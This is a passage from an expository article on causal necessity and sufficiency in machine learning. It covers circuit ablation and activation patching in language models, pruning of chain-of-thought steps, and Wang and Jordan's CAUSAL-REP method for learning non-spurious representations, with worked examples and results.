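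They also checked for backups by deleting the circuit and searching again, and found no strong replacement. This makes it more likely that the 20 connections were necessary for the task. The larger circuits did not generalise as well as the full models. When Punzo and colleagues changed both the source of the sentences and the type of answer, the circuits alone were right 5 to 52 per cent of the time, compared with 84 to 94 per cent for the full models.

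### Parts that every task needs

A part can be necessary for a task because it is necessary for almost everything the model does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this with five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they ranked the model's attention heads and MLP blocks by estimated importance and kept the top 10 per cent. They defined the task's circuit as the parts kept for at least half of the examples. They then did the same with individual neurons.

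Their necessity score subtracts the damage done by ablating a random set of the same size and composition:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

If accuracy is 80 per cent normally, 70 per cent without the random set and 20 per cent without the circuit, necessity is (70 − 20)/80 = 0.625. Most of the circuits were clearly necessary by this measure, although those for Boolean logic scored low.

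Li and Subramani added two measures. Consistency is the share of an example's top-ranked parts that belong to the task's circuit, averaged over examples. The specificity gap is the fall in accuracy on a task after ablating its own circuit, minus the average fall after ablating the other tasks' circuits. They ranked the parts with EAP-IG and RelP, which use gradients to estimate each part's effect without patching it separately.

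| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median consistency, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median consistency, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

When circuits were made of heads and MLP blocks, ablating another task's circuit damaged performance on a task almost as much as ablating its own. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of which were whole MLP blocks. Disabling such a circuit to remove one ability would probably damage several others. Addition was a partial exception, since ablating the parts that belonged only to its circuit removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

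Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. This need not conflict with the reusable groups that Shilov and colleagues found, because the two studies looked at different things. The top 10 per cent of neurons is at least 22,900 per example, many of which probably matter little, and a set of science questions calls for many different computations. The groups of Shilov and colleagues had at most 128 neurons and mostly did narrow jobs, such as completing one common phrase.

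### What patching can establish

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often claim more than their experiments support. A patching experiment may show that changing some components shifts a model's output on average over a set of prompts. Researchers then often call those components "the mechanism" for the behaviour. According to Joshi and colleagues, the experiment shows only that the components are sufficient. Other components might have the same effect, and calling these ones necessary makes the counterfactual claim that, on a particular input, the output would have been different without them.

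In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. That figure depends on the study's ranking of verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely.

Patching can test necessity, but only when it copies activations from a text that lacks the behaviour into one that shows it. Blicharz and Grunwald ran such a test by copying values from human texts into AI-written ones. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions as a practical step.

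Their warning about averages is sound. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 prompts, and ablating a component turns 20 refusals into answers and 20 answers into refusals. The refusal rate is still 50 per cent, so the average effect is zero, but the component was necessary for 20 of the 50 refusals, which gives it a probability of necessity (PN) of 0.4. In Pearl's betting game, individual effects also cancel out in the average.

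But researchers can remove the component and rerun each prompt with the same random draws, so they do not need to rely on the average. Shilov and colleagues tested their groups this way, one text at a time.

Rerunning the model "without the component" can mean setting the component's activations to zero, to an average or to their values on another text. These methods can give different results, and all three may put the network in a state it never reaches normally. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with averages in place of zeros and reached the same conclusions, but researchers have to check this each time.

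Joshi and colleagues point out that the experimenter also has to decide what to hold fixed. In the self-repair example, A is unnecessary if B is free to respond and an actual cause if B is frozen. Both runs are exact, so the choice depends on the experimenter's goal. An experimenter who wants to disable a behaviour should let B respond, because B will respond in the deployed model, but one who wants to know how the model produced its original output should freeze B.

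Rerunning one prompt does not show what would happen on others, or that a component is the only one that could do its job. Li and Subramani's two ranking methods gave quite different circuits for the same task. The overlap in heads and MLP blocks averaged 0.23, where 0 means no shared parts and 1 means identical circuits. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

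Showing that a component affects a model's behavior does not establish what the component represents. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a direction in a model's activations that reliably induces refusal when researchers add it. Researchers can use the direction to control the model, but it may combine several concepts, and the model may not use it when it refuses without this intervention.

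### Written reasoning steps

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model reads these steps as it continues, so a step can be a cause of the answer, and researchers can edit it without intervening on activations. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such edits to shorten chains. It defines a chain as sufficient if inserting it would turn a wrong answer into the right one. A step is necessary if replacing it, and letting the model continue from there, would turn the right answer into a wrong one.

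Their method works as follows:

1. Check that the full chain leads to the known correct answer.
2. Take one step, have a model replace it, and let the model continue to an answer. Do this several times, without reusing the content of the original step or of those that followed it.
3. Have a model score each new chain for soundness.
4. Estimate the step's PNS as 1 minus the average score, and delete the step if this is below a threshold.

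One of their example questions is to compute 99² + 99 + 1. Suppose a chain works out that 99² = 9,801, checks this by long multiplication, and then adds 99 and 1 to get 9,901. If nine out of ten continuations without the check are sound, the check has a PNS of 0.1 and the method deletes it. If only two out of ten are sound without the first step, that step has a PNS of 0.8 and the method keeps it.

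The ban on reusing content stops the model from repairing the chain by writing the missing step again. Other choices take the method further from Pearl's quantities. It counts a chain as sufficient if the answer is right, without testing whether the model would have been wrong with no chain. A step's necessity also depends on which model writes the continuations, since a stronger model can skip more steps.

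On GSM-8k, a set of school maths problems, pruning cut Qwen-2.5-72B's chains from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0 and raised accuracy from 90 to 97 per cent. But the pruning used the correct answers, so this result is weak evidence of how a model would do on new problems. Yu and colleagues therefore gave models pruned chains as examples in the prompt, or trained them on 1,229 pruned chains. In the table, "before" means unpruned examples for prompted models and the original model for trained models.

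| Model | Use of pruned chains | Test | Words, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | examples | GSM-8k | 157, 52 | 97.6%, 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | examples | MATH-500 (harder) | 599, 137 | 93.2%, 96.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | examples | MATH-500 | 282, 197 | 84.0%, 81.2% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | training | MATH-500 | 1,325, 1,041 | 84.6%, 91.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | training | MATH-500 | 1,442, 912 | 76.4%, 78.2% |

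The chains became shorter in every row, and accuracy usually stayed about the same or improved. Brevity alone does not explain this accuracy, because a prompting method that asks for minimal notes cut DeepSeek-V3's chains on MATH-500 to 31 words, but accuracy fell to 55.6 per cent.

The benefit of pruning the training data is less clear. Training on the unpruned chains gave R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B a higher accuracy of 81.6 per cent, with 1,457 words, but lowered the accuracy of Phi-4-mini-reasoning from 85.8 to 59.8 per cent. Yu and colleagues also checked the pruned chains by hand, which may account for some of the improvement.

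A step in a model's chain of thought can be necessary for the final answer without describing how the model reached that step's result. Suppose a chain contains the line "99² = 9,801, because (100 − 1)² = 10,000 − 200 + 1". Deleting the line may well make the answer wrong, since later steps use 9,801. But the model may have recalled 9,801 from its training data and added the algebra because explanations usually include some. Editing the text tests whether the line affects later steps, not whether it accurately describes the computation in the activations that produced it.

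An unnecessary step may still be a true report of something the model had already worked out internally, since models can calculate without writing anything down. Given "Prime factorization: 799 = 17 x", Llama-3.1-8B continues with 47, and Shilov and colleagues found a group of 42 neurons whose removal changes this to 43. If the model then explained that it had used long division, deleting the explanation could not show whether that was true, because the model had already written 47. Finding out would take experiments on the neurons that produced the answer.

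## Defining sufficient and efficient representations

Most of the tests described so far are meant to identify what causes a model's output. Someone training a new model also needs to know what causes the label. If most of the dogs in a photo collection are standing on grass, a neural network may learn to recognise the grass, much as the camel classifier relied on sand, and then fail on dogs at the beach. Wang and Jordan (2024), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, use PS and PN to define what the network should have learned instead.

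Wang and Jordan's definitions apply to a representation Z = f(X), which condenses an input such as the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit or the 5,000 word counts of a product review. Engineers often get a representation by training a network to predict labels and keeping the numbers from its top layer. Wang and Jordan want a representation to be non-spurious, so that it captures features that determine the label, and efficient, so that it captures nothing redundant.

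### A causal model of labelled photographs

In Wang and Jordan's causal model, a hidden common cause C influences all the pixels X₁, …, Xₘ, and the pixels determine the label Y:

Xⱼ = hⱼ(C, noise) for each pixel j

Y = h(X₁, …, Xₘ, noise)

C could be the design of the picture, which makes neighbouring pixels similar. Y depends only on X because annotators label what they see. If a photographer takes a picture of a dog completely hidden by a bush, the label is "no dog". Nothing confounds the whole picture with its label, but C can still make one part of the picture a misleading guide to the label.

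Suppose C is the setting, with half the photographs taken in parks and half in living rooms. Within each setting, grass and dogs' faces occur independently. Annotators write "dog" whenever they see a dog's face.

| Setting | Photographs with grass | Photographs with a dog's face |
|---|---|---|
| Park | 90% | 80% |
| Living room | 10% | 20% |

Of the photographs with grass, 74 per cent are labelled "dog", compared with 26 per cent of those without. The grass does not affect the annotators, but it is a sign that the photograph was taken in a park.

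Z does not appear in the model's equations. Wang and Jordan explain that the variables in a structural causal model must be related by functions with random noise, whereas Z is an exact function of X. Treating Z as a separate variable is also impractical, because an intervention on Z has to be an intervention on X. If Z is the average brightness of two pixels, for example, changing Z requires changing at least one of them.

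Many changes to X would produce the same change in Z. To remove a dog's face from a photograph, one could erase the dog or turn its head away. Wang and Jordan therefore define do(Z = z) as a functional intervention, which keeps C fixed and draws a new picture at random from those that C could have produced and that have f(X) = z. Summing over settings c and pictures x gives

P(y | do(Z = z)) = Σ P(c) × P(x | c, f(x) = z) × P(y | x)

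For grass, this means keeping half the photographs in parks and half in living rooms, then replacing each with one that has grass and the same setting. The share labelled "dog" is then (80 + 20)/2 = 50 per cent. Using photographs without grass instead also gives 50 per cent, so the 48-point difference in the data was entirely due to the setting.

The formula describes the new collection as a whole, but PS and PN compare a photograph with an altered version of itself. Wang and Jordan therefore add the condition "all else equal", so that adding grass to a picture of a sofa leaves the sofa unchanged.

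### Faces, grass and legs

Let Y(Z = z) be the label a photograph would get if its representation were set to z. For a photograph with representation z and label y, the definitions are:

- Non-spuriousness is PS, or P(Y(Z = z) = y | Z ≠ z, Y ≠ y).
- Efficiency is PN, or P(Y(Z ≠ z) ≠ y | Z = z, Y = y).
- The measure of both together is PNS, or P(Y(Z = z) = y, Y(Z ≠ z) ≠ y).

Adding a dog's face to a photograph without a dog makes annotators write "dog", so the face has a probability of sufficiency (PS) of 1. Adding grass does not, so grass has a PS of 0. Removing the face from a photograph labelled "dog" removes the label, so the face also has a probability of necessity (PN) of 1.

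Wang and Jordan's example of an inefficient representation is "dog face plus four legs". Adding both produces the label, so its PS is 1. But someone could turn the combination off by removing a leg, and annotators would still write "dog". To calculate its PN, suppose that 100 photographs from a single setting look like this:

| Photographs | Dog's face | Four legs visible | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
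| 40 | yes | yes | dog |
| 10 | yes | no | dog |
| 30 | no | yes | no dog |
| 20 | no | no | no dog |

For the 40 photographs in the first row, turning the combination off means replacing each photograph with one drawn from the other 60. Ten of those 60 still show a dog's face, so the label disappears in 50 of 60 cases, and PN is 0.83.

The low score depends on the ten dogs whose legs are partly out of view. Wang and Jordan assume for simplicity that dogs always have four legs. If photographs also always showed all four, every replacement would lack the face, and PN would be 1. The legs would then be completely redundant, but the efficiency score would not show it.

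### Scoring a whole dataset

To score a representation on a dataset of n photographs, Wang and Jordan multiply the PNS values for the individual photographs:

PNSₙ = PNS(z₁, y₁) × PNS(z₂, y₂) × … × PNS(zₙ, yₙ)

Because the score is the product of the PNS values, a single low value reduces it sharply. A representation with a PNS of 0.9 on each of ten photographs scores 0.35, while one with a PNS of 1 on nine of them and 0.1 on the tenth scores 0.1, although its average PNS is slightly higher.

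A single photograph can even reduce the score to 0. Suppose the representation records only whether a dog's face is visible, and one dog in the dataset is facing away, so its photograph shows no face but is labeled "dog". The PNS for this photograph is above 0 only if adding a face would sometimes stop annotators from labeling it "dog". That never happens, so the whole product is 0, however well the representation fits the other photographs.

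### Scoring each dimension given the others

Wang and Jordan also define a conditional PNS for each dimension of a representation. It changes one dimension, Zⱼ, and holds the others at their actual values:

P(Y(Zⱼ = zⱼ, others fixed) = y, Y(Zⱼ ≠ zⱼ, others fixed) ≠ y)

In a photograph of a dog's face and four legs, the face has a conditional PNS of 1 because removing it while keeping the legs changes the label. The legs have a conditional PNS of 0 because hiding a leg while keeping the face does not change the label. The unconditional PNS for the face and legs together was 0.83, which does not show which part is redundant.

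Wang and Jordan illustrate the need for the conditional version with a label Y = X₁ + noise and a representation with two dimensions:

Z₁ = X₁

Z₂ = Z₁ + a small random error

Z₂ might be a neighbouring pixel that nearly duplicates Z₁. Together, Z₁ and Z₂ determine Y as well as Z₁ does alone, and they contain hardly any useless information, so the pair's unconditional PNS is high. But Z₂ adds nothing useful once Z₁ is known, so its conditional PNS is low.

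Because Y is now continuous, the definition of PNS needs a threshold. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous and Vector Variables* (2024) defines PNS for a threshold y and two values of the cause, x₀ and x₁, as the probability that the outcome would be below y if the cause were x₀ and at least y if it were x₁. As a numerical example, let the threshold be 2, Z₁ be 3, Z₂ be 3.01 and the noise in Y be tiny.

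| Change | Y before | Y after | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dimensions set to 1 | about 3 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Only Z₂ set to 1 | about 3 | about 3 | about 0 |
| Only Z₁ set to 1 | about 3 | about 1 | about 1 |

The last row requires a picture with Z₁ = 1 and Z₂ = 3.01, which the data would almost never contain. If we instead drew alternative values of Z₁ from pictures with Z₂ = 3.01, they would all be very close to 3, and Y would stay above 2. Z₁ would then also have a conditional PNS of about 0, even though it is the only cause of Y in the representation.

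The conditional version can also undervalue features that are each sufficient alone. Suppose annotators label a photograph "dog" if they see either a dog's face or a dog's tail. This is the OR pattern again, so in a photograph with both, each feature has a conditional PNS of 0. Dropping one feature makes sense if the two always appear together, but not if some photographs show only a face and others only a tail.

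### The statistical ideal

Statisticians have an older definition of a summary that keeps only what matters. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) defines a summary Z of an input X as sufficient for Y if X provides no further information about Y once Z is known. The whole input, such as a full photograph, is always sufficient. A sufficient summary is minimal if it can be calculated from every other sufficient summary, which means it contains no information that any of them lacks.

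The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999, turns this ideal into something a computer can optimise. It looks for the Z that minimises

I(X; Z) − β × I(Z; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one variable contains about another. The first term measures how much information Z contains about the photograph, and the second measures how much it contains about the label. The weight β sets the balance between them.

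Suppose half the photographs show dogs, and that every photograph with a dog's face has grass and no other photograph does. Photographers also used a flash for half the pictures at random, and the flash is visible in the image. With β = 2, the results are:

| Representation | Bits about the photograph | Bits about the label | Objective (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
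| Face | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Grass | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Face and grass | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Face and flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The information bottleneck discards the flash but doesn't distinguish the face from the grass. Because the two are perfectly correlated, each is a minimal sufficient statistic, and so is the pair, since including both adds no information. Only the face has a high probability of sufficiency (PS), because adding grass to a picture of a sofa would not lead anyone to label it "dog".

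That last judgment comes from knowing how annotators work. No photograph in this collection has grass without a dog, so there is no picture to draw for a functional intervention that adds only grass. In Wang and Jordan's model, C must fix any two features that always occur together. Their definitions distinguish the face from the grass, but the difference could not be learned from these data.

The causal and statistical ideals agree more often than this example suggests. In the earlier collection of parks and living rooms, some photographs have grass without a dog and others have a dog without grass. Once we know whether there is a face, the grass adds no information about the label, so the face alone is the minimal sufficient statistic. Wang and Jordan generalize this point. For a yes-or-no label, the probability of "yes" given the picture, E[Y | X], would be both the minimal sufficient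 statistic and the best necessary and sufficient representation. But the data can't determine this probability for kinds of picture that never occur, and many functions that fit the observed pictures equally well disagree about the others. So in their model, the causal definitions matter mainly because real data leave out some kinds of picture.

If something confounds X with Y, the two ideals differ even with complete data. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, give the example of mutations in a mouse gene and the animal's body mass. Wild-derived mice are lighter than laboratory mice and have different mutations. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, all the wild-derived mice are light and all the laboratory mice heavy, and a harmless mutation occurs in 90 per cent of the wild-derived mice and 10 per cent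 of the laboratory mice. The mutation provides 0.53 bits of information about body mass, so the ordinary bottleneck rewards keeping it, although editing the gene would not change body mass.

Simoes and colleagues replace I(Z; Y) with the information that setting Z would give about Y, which for this mutation is 0. Calculating this requires the effect of X on Y, which they get by adjusting for mouse strain. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) instead uses a known causal structure to exclude some pathways from the start. Wang and Jordan don't need to adjust for a confounder between X and Y, because their annotators see the whole image and nothing else.

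### What replaces a missing feature

Even a yes-or-no feature such as a dog's face can be missing in many ways, so "Z differs from z" requires a distribution over the alternatives. Wang and Jordan draw the alternatives from the data, in proportion to how common they are. PN depends on this choice, just as it depends on the reference distribution used to explain a classifier.

In one of their examples, most photographs without a dog's face show dogs facing away, which annotators still label "dog". Suppose this is true of 45 out of 60 such photographs. Removing a face then leaves the label unchanged three times out of four, so the face has a PN of 0.25. If none of the 60 showed a dog, PN would be 1. The face is therefore an efficient feature only in the second collection, although the annotators follow the same rule in both.

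One of Wang and Jordan's reasons for using causal definitions is that a sufficient cause of the label is likely to remain informative in a new dataset. They later acknowledge that a functional intervention, unlike one that fixes every pixel, can have a different effect when the mix of pictures changes. This weakens that reason, because better predictions on new data are not guaranteed. Wang and Jordan add that ordinary causal effects have the same limitation. For example, if age affects how well a treatment works, the treatment's average effect depends on the ages of the patients.

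The alternative can also be chosen in other ways. In their experiments, Simoes and colleagues give every value of X equal weight, so the score doesn't depend on how common each value is, but the comparison may include combinations that never occur. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous and Vector Variables* specifies both values, which makes the comparison explicit, but a feature with many values then has many scores.

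Testing such a claim on real photographs also requires deciding which edits count as changing the feature. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show how this decision can make a causal model impossible to refute. Suppose a researcher claims that grass does not affect the label, but the labels change when an editor adds grass to some photographs. The researcher could reply that the edit must have altered something else as well, so it was not an intervention on grass alone. If researchers accept an edit as the right intervention only when it has the predicted effect, every model that fits the original data will pass. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that tests of causal models always rely on assumptions about which actions count as which interventions. The researcher should therefore specify the acceptable edits before seeing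 any new labels.

### Labels that cause the features

Wang and Jordan's model requires the picture to cause the label. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) test this by asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. The answer can differ for two labels of the same image. A dermatologist who rates a photograph of a mole as "benign" or "suspicious" might well change the rating if someone edited the mole's outline. A biopsy result would stay the same because it depends on the tissue. The disease causes both the biopsy result and the mole's appearance.

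With biopsy results as labels, every feature of the photograph has a PS and PN of 0, because editing a picture can't cause or cure cancer. The definitions therefore can't distinguish an irregular outline, which may be very useful for diagnosis, from the colour of the ruler beside the mole. The same problem arises with brain scans used to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020) likens the patterns in such scans to symptoms, such as the tremor a motion sensor records in someone with Parkinson's disease. Wang and Jordan leave an extension to labels that the input doesn't affect for future work.

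Some inputs contain both causes and effects of the label. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizable Information Theoretic Causal Representation*, point out that the information bottleneck can't separate them, because both are closely correlated with the label. A thermometer's reading predicts the air temperature, but putting the thermometer in hot water doesn't warm the air. Yang and colleagues therefore add a PNS-based term meant to favour causes over effects. Causes are needed to change the temperature, but the thermometer's reading is still worth keeping if the goal is only to know it.

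It can also be hard to tell which kind of label one has. Castro and colleagues mention labels taken from radiologists' reports. These labels seem to depend only on the scan, but the radiologist may also have seen blood tests. In that case the disease affects the label through the blood tests as well as through the image, and Wang and Jordan's assumption fails.

Even when annotators see only the image, the definitions identify what causes the annotators' labels, including their mistakes. Castro and colleagues note that a model trained on hand-drawn tumour outlines learns to copy the people who drew them, and may not find the true edge of the tumour. If annotators tend to call a blurry brown shape a dog when it is on grass and a cushion when it is on a sofa, then grass is a cause of the label "dog" for those pictures. Its PS is above 0, and a representation that ignored the grass would predict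 those labels less accurately.

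## Learning sufficient and efficient representations from data

Calculating the PNS of a representation requires knowing how annotators would label each photograph with and without a feature, but a dataset contains only one version of each photograph. Wang and Jordan therefore replace PNS with a lower bound that depends only on the effects of interventions, work out when ordinary data are enough to determine those effects, and use the result in a training algorithm called CAUSAL-REP.

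### A lower bound to maximise

For a representation with value z and a label y, the bound is

PNS ≥ P(y | do(Z = z)) − P(y | do(Z ≠ z))

This extends Tian and Pearl's bound for yes-or-no causes, such as the revision course, to representations with any number of values. Wang and Jordan train on the lower bound rather than the upper one because only a high lower bound guarantees a high PNS.

In one of their simulations, a yes-or-no feature Z₁ determines a label Y₁, except that random noise reverses the label 20 per cent of the time:

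Y₁ = Z₁ XOR Bernoulli(0.2)

XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. Bernoulli(0.2) is 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0.

| Noise | Share of cases | Y₁ under do(Z₁ = 1) | Y₁ under do(Z₁ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 1 |

Setting Z₁ to 1 makes the label 1 in 80 per cent of cases, and setting Z₁ to 0 makes it 1 in 20 per cent, so the bound is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The true PNS is 0.8, the share of cases in the first row. The gap of 0.2 is the share in the second row, where the feature prevents the label that it usually produces. Monotonicity rules out such cases, so it fails in this simulation.

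No amount of data on Z₁ and Y₁ would reveal the gap, just as the trial could not distinguish the two colleges.

The gap between PNS and its bound can also change which of two features ranks higher. If feature A produces the label in 50 per cent of cases and never prevents it, its bound and its PNS are both 0.5. If feature B produces the label in 70 per cent of cases and prevents it in the other 30 per cent, its PNS is 0.7 but its bound is only 0.4. Training on the bound would favour A, even though B has the higher PNS. That may be sensible, since A never prevents the label.

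The bound holds only if its two probabilities describe real interventions. The simulation also includes Z₂, a copy of Z₁ that is wrong with probability p and has no effect on Y₁. Wang and Jordan report that the calculated PNS of Z₂ for Y₁ rises as the copy becomes more accurate, which they find intuitive because Z₂ becomes a better surrogate for Z₁. With p = 0.1, Y₁ is 1 in 71 per cent of cases where Z₂ = 1 and in 24 per cent where Z₂ = 0, a difference of 0.47. But changing Z₂ alone never changes Y₁, so the true PNS is 0, and 0.47 cannot be a lower bound on it. The conditional version, which holds Z₁ fixed, correctly gives 0. CAUSAL-REP uses the conditional version, but this helps only if Z₁ is among the variables it holds fixed.

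### Why the data leave the labelling rule open

In Wang and Jordan's causal model, nothing confounds the relationship between a picture and its label, so it might seem that P(Y | X), the probability of each label given all the pixels, is enough to predict the effect of any intervention.

Real pictures fill very little of the space of possible pictures, since their neighbouring pixels nearly always have similar values. They lie on a thin surface inside that much larger space. This is a difficulty because the data show how annotators label pictures on the surface but not pictures off it, such as random static.

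Suppose two pixels always have the same brightness, and the label equals that brightness. All the rules in this table fit the data perfectly.

| Rule | Prediction when both pixels are 1 | Prediction when the first is 1 and the second is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Y = X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Y = X₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Y = 3X₁ − 2X₂ | 1 | 3 |

Adding any multiple of X₁ − X₂ to a rule that fits gives another rule that fits, because X₁ − X₂ is 0 for every picture in the data. A network trained on these pictures may learn any of these rules. The rules give different outputs when the two pixels differ, as they do after an intervention that changes only the first pixel and produces a picture like the one in the last column. Wang and Jordan say the same problem causes networks to learn spurious features.

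### Three conditions for calculating the bound

Wang and Jordan avoid the problem by considering only representations that use a small part of the input, such as a few pixels that are far apart. They prove that the data determine the effect of setting such a representation if three conditions hold:

- Pinpointability: the picture reveals the value of C, the hidden common cause that makes the pixels resemble one another.
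- Positivity: every value of the pixels that the representation uses can occur with every value of C.
- Observability: every combination of values of those pixels can occur.

Pinpointability is plausible when C is simple and there are many pixels. For example, if each of 784 pixels were an independent noisy reading of a single number C, with a standard error of 1, their average would estimate C with a standard error of about 0.04.

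In the earlier collection of park and living-room pictures, positivity would fail for grass if no living room contained any. It always fails for a representation that uses the whole picture, because the whole picture reveals C, so it can occur with only one value of C. Observability rules out the pair of identical pixels, because the two pixels never differ in the data.

When all three conditions hold, the intervention formula simplifies to

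P(y | do(Z = z)) = Σ P(c) × P(y | z, c)

This compares pictures with the same value of C, then averages over C. For the parks and living rooms, the bound is 0 for grass and 1 for a dog's face.

### From the bound to an algorithm

CAUSAL-REP learns a representation with several dimensions, Z₁ to Z_d, in four steps:

1. Fit a factor model, which explains the many pixels or word counts by a few hidden numbers, and use it to estimate C for each example. Stop if the estimates are too uncertain.
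2. Choose a family of possible representations, such as small neural networks or weighted averages of word counts.
3. Within that family, find the representation with the highest score on the objective below.
4. Train a predictor of the label that uses Z and ignores C.

The objective in the third step is

Σⱼ log(PNS bound for Zⱼ, with the other dimensions held fixed) + λ × R

where R combines two penalties and λ sets their weight. The first penalty concerns positivity. It regresses each dimension on C and averages log(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the dimension's variation that C explains. The penalty is −0.69 if C explains half of the variation and −4.6 if it explains 99 per cent. The second penalty shrinks the representation's weights so that it depends on few pixels, which makes observability more likely.

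If the regression in the first penalty is linear, it can miss a violation of positivity. For example, when C is distributed symmetrically around 0, a dimension equal to C² has an R² of 0, although C determines it completely.

The fourth step leaves out C because the algorithm does nothing to make the relationship between C and the label reliable. Parks may appear with dogs in one collection and with cyclists in another.

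The logarithm can be undefined when labels are noisy. In the XOR simulation, 20 per cent of cases have a label that disagrees with Z₁. For a case with Z₁ = 1 and Y₁ = 0, the bound is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which has no real logarithm. Multiplying such bounds across a dataset, as Wang and Jordan's formula does, can also produce a number that is not a lower bound. For two of these cases, the bounds multiply to (−0.6)² = 0.36, but the true PNS values multiply to 0.2² = 0.04.

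For linear models, Wang and Jordan use approximations that avoid the logarithm of a negative number. If each dimension has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with C, the score of dimension j becomes

n × βⱼ² / 2σ² + constant

where n is the number of examples, σ² is the variance of the noise, and βⱼ is the dimension's coefficient when one regresses the label on Z and C together. With 1,000 examples and σ² = 1, a coefficient of 0.5 contributes 125 and a coefficient of 0.1 contributes 5.

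The derivation uses one approximation that is accurate only when certain quantities are close to 0 and another that is accurate only when a difference between those quantities is close to 1, so the two cannot both be accurate. For example, the logarithm of a bound of 0.1 is −2.3, but the second approximation gives −0.9. The linear version of CAUSAL-REP is therefore better understood as a search for features that still predict the label strongly once C is known. That is a reasonable aim, but the method's scores shouldn't be read as estimates of PNS.

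### Features that CAUSAL-REP cannot learn

Wang and Jordan show that when a dog's face and grass always appear together, CAUSAL-REP learns neither feature. The face and the grass occupy different pixels, which are independent given C in the causal model. Two features that always agree can be independent given C only if C determines both. Positivity then fails for both, so the algorithm excludes them.

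This is a cautious way to fail, because the data contain no evidence for choosing the face over the grass. But a predictor with neither feature would have to guess the labels of new photographs from the same source, while an ordinary network would label them perfectly using either one.

A real feature can also disappear into C when no spurious feature is present. In an example from Wang and Jordan, every pixel equals the first pixel plus a little independent noise:

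Xⱼ = X₁ + noiseⱼ

The factor model treats X₁ as the common cause C, so the algorithm learns its representation from the small differences that remain. If annotators label pictures by their overall brightness, C already includes the cause of the label. Wang and Jordan concede that CAUSAL-REP misses necessary and sufficient features that also make pixels vary together, such as backgrounds and textures.

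Wang and Jordan expect the losses to be smaller near the centre of a picture, where objects vary more. But an object such as a dog's face also makes thousands of pixels change together, and a factor model that reconstructs the photograph well has to record that shared change. A richer factor model describes the data better, but it leaves less for the representation to capture and makes the hidden factors, C, harder to pinpoint. They choose the number of factors by searching for a model that fits the data and leaves little uncertainty about C. They report that the learned representation can be sensitive to these settings, most often when the useful features are highly correlated with C.

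### Digits, faces and reviews

Wang and Jordan tested CAUSAL-REP mainly by changing the relationship between a spurious feature and the label after training. The results date from February 2022 or earlier and come from small models, such as a two-layer network with 20 outputs.

Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits in red or green. The researchers used only 3s and 8s, made most of the 3s red and most of the 8s green for training, and swapped the colours for testing. They also reversed a quarter of the labels at random, which limits accuracy to 75 per cent. If the colour matches the digit in 90 per cent of training images and 10 per cent of test images, the two features give these accuracies:

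| Feature used | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 70% | 30% |

CAUSAL-REP's accuracy on the test images stayed close to 75 per cent at every strength of the spurious correlation. As the correlation rose, accuracy fell quickly for both an ordinary network and a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses images into a few numbers without using labels. CAUSAL-REP was more accurate than both when the correlation exceeded 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, its accuracy changed little as the number of dimensions in the factor model varied from 16 to 256.

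A version of the method for unlabelled images makes several altered copies of each image and treats the identity of the original as the label. Wang and Jordan compared this with contrastive learning, which also trains a network to recognise copies of the same image. They gave the digits misleading positions and colours, but the copies for contrastive learning varied only in position. Contrastive learning did worse once the spurious correlation passed 0.7, because nothing in its training discouraged it from using colour. It might have done better with copies that also varied in colour, but a researcher would have to know in advance that colour was the problem.

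The results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, were much weaker. The researchers selected 5,000 training photographs in which two attributes usually occurred together, such as arched eyebrows and earrings, and trained models to predict one of them. For five of the seven pairs, they reversed the correlation in the test photographs, from about 0.8 to about −0.8. For the other two pairs, which involve being male, they reduced it from 0.89 to below 0.1.

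| Attribute to predict | Correlated attribute | CAUSAL-REP | Ordinary network | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arched eyebrows | Bags under eyes | 0.539 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Arched eyebrows | Earrings | 0.521 | 0.504 | 0.494 |
| Attractive | Necklace | 0.537 | 0.505 | 0.485 |
| Black hair | Open mouth | 0.594 | 0.566 | 0.505 |
| Moustache | Black hair | 0.525 | 0.512 | 0.540 |
| Goatee | Male | 0.728 | 0.566 | 0.867 |
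| Moustache | Male | 0.787 | 0.555 | 0.855 |

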